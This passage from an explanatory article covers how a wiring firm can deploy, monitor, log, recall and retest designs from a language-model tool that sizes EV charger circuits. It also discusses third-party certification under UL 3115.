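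Five hundred jobs are too few to confirm a dangerous error rate of 0.093%, but they can reveal a tool that is much worse on real messages than on test cases. If the true rate were 0.093%, the chance of three or more dangerous errors in 500 jobs would be only about 1%.

Supervised use begins with visible conduit because an electrician can see a wrong cable and replace it without opening a wall. A wrong cable in visible conduit is no less dangerous in service than one inside a wall, so someone sizes every circuit independently at this stage.

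Anyone in the firm, including an apprentice, should be able to stop the tool immediately. Only the people who approved a stage should be able to restart it, and they should not have sales targets that depend on their decision.

### What to record and watch

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the system against its requirements while it runs and switches to a backup if necessary. In the charger tool, a program can confirm the model's version before each job and send the job to an electrician if the version has changed. Offline monitoring checks for changes in the outside world that make the requirements out of date. When hospitals began to use an AI tool for prostate cancer, for example, its developers found that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard missing from their original analysis.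 A wiring firm might discover that customers have started to buy chargers that also feed power back into the house, which nobody considered when writing the permitted task.

The log has to connect an error to buildings. For each job it should hold:

- the address, the electrician's original message and the confirmed form
- the versions of the model, prompt, retrieved code text, code edition and calculator
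- the design, the reviewer's name and anything the reviewer changed
- the cable, breaker and charger setting actually installed

The last entry matters because installers sometimes substitute what they have in the van. The firm should keep these records for as long as it could face a claim, preferably for the life of the circuit.

Each dangerous error that a reviewer catches is a near miss, and the firm should count them. At a rate of 0.093%, reviewers would find about nine real errors in 10,000 designs. If they found 20, the tool would almost certainly be worse than the safety case allows. A falling count could mean either that the tool has improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking. The firm can tell which by checking whether reviewers still catch the planted errors.

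Staff also need an easy way to report a suspicious design, even if it never caused a fault. Otherwise a firm may first hear about a problem from outsiders, as Bunnings seems to have done with the extension-lead advice listed in the AI Incident Database.

The firm should trace each failed inspection back to its log, because failures are valuable evidence. A pass is much less informative, since few inspectors recalculate the load. The firm can get better feedback by revisiting, say, 100 random installations a year to check the charger's current setting and the terminals' temperature under full load.

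### Recalling designs

Suppose that after 40,000 designs, an electrician notices that the tool wrongly records NM-B cable as conduit when it passes through a short pipe. The firm searches the log for messages that mention a pipe and finds 300. It recalculates the designs for those with the correct wiring method and finds that 20 houses have 6 AWG cable where they need 4 AWG.

An electrician can make these circuits compliant on the first visit by turning the charger down from 48 amperes to 40, for which 6 AWG NM-B cable is thick enough. Charging then takes a little longer until the firm replaces the cable. If the earth were missing, the owner would need a phone call the same day telling them to stop using the charger.

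Without the log, the firm would have had to inspect all 40,000 houses or leave the faults unfound. The recall also affects the approval, because twenty latent faults in 40,000 designs is five times the limit in the top claim. That defeats the claim, so the firm has to stop using the tool.

### Why fires are poor feedback

A firm that waits for fires will learn almost nothing about how safe its tool is. Suppose 100,000 houses contain eight latent faults, and each fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire in a given year. The firm would expect one fire in 125 years. If the tool were ten times worse and left 80 faults, the firm would expect one fire in about 12 years, and would still have a 67% chance of seeing none in the first five years.

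Fires from other causes would also make fires caused by the tool hard to detect. Wiring already starts roughly 15 fires a year for every 100,000 American homes, so one more would not stand out. The fire may also destroy the cable that caused it, the house may have changed hands, and official fire categories have no entry for designs from a language model. Even if an investigator identifies an undersized cable, nobody is obliged to tell the firm whose software chose it.

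A fire still deserves a full investigation, because tracing one fault can help find others with the same cause. For routine feedback, the firm has to rely on earlier signs such as near misses, failed inspections and hot terminals.

### Retesting after a change

Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment stage to the first release and every later update. The four most likely changes to the charger tool need somewhat different work.

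| Change | What can go wrong | What the firm repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any ability may get worse | The full test, and planted errors based on the new model's mistakes |
| Prompt | A fix for one error causes another | The full test, on cases that nobody used to write the fix |
| Retrieved code text | A table goes missing, or two editions mix | All cases that depend on the changed passages, and a random sample of the rest |
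| Code edition | Answers that used to be correct become wrong | The answer key, the calculator's tables and the rule checker, then the full test |

Retesting takes less work when the model changes than when a new code edition comes out. For a new model, the firm already has the correct answers to its private test cases, and a program can compare the model's cable sizes with them overnight. For a new edition, electricians have to review those answers, which could take 2,000 hours for 6,000 cases. The firm can avoid much of this work by identifying which cases the new edition affects, provided that a second person checks the list.

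Firms will be most tempted to approve small prompt changes without testing, since these take a minute to make and usually fix something. A firm would do better to collect them and release one tested version once or twice a year. If an error is too dangerous to leave until the next release, electricians can stop using the model and go back to a form and a calculator.

### Independent certificates and suppliers' own declarations

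A firm that buys a tool would like someone else to have done much of this work. The supplier may declare that its product is safe or meets a standard. It knows the product best and can update the declaration with every release, but it also profits from a favourable declaration. An independent certifier can examine confidential documents that a customer would never see, but the supplier normally pays for the certificate, and the software may change soon after certification.

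No certifier appears to offer a scheme specifically for tools that design wiring. The closest is UL 3115, a set of requirements for AI-based products that the American testing company UL Solutions published on 31 October 2025. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives AI safety functions in circuit breakers as one example and customer-service applications that use language models as another. A retailer's chatbot could therefore fit the scheme, and a cable-sizing tool probably could too. The scheme supplements the standards for particular products.

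UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March. One went to a smart-building platform from Omniconn, and the other to an AI agent from Qcells that plans energy use in data centres. Like the charger tool, the Qcells agent must have its plans approved by a human operator before anything happens to the equipment.

It is less clear how much testing supports a certificate. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that the company was delivering the service "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". Yet UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* lists audits, stress tests and demonstrations that its staff witnessed. The two accounts are compatible if Qcells ran the tests and UL watched or read the results. The case study does mention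 "customer-performed testing", but it reports no error rate.

Slone also said that a certificate applies to one version of a product and one use at a particular time, and does not mean the product is risk-free. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* is further from what a wiring firm needs, because it certifies AI systems against ethical criteria.

A buyer should ask which version and use a certificate covers, who ran the tests, and whether the supplier will share the report. A good UL 3115 report could partly fill the gaps that AMLAS leaves for a firm with a rented model, such as how the supplier controls changes and handles faults. It could not replace the 6,000 circuits or the 60 planted errors, because the certifier has not seen the firm's jobs or reviewers.
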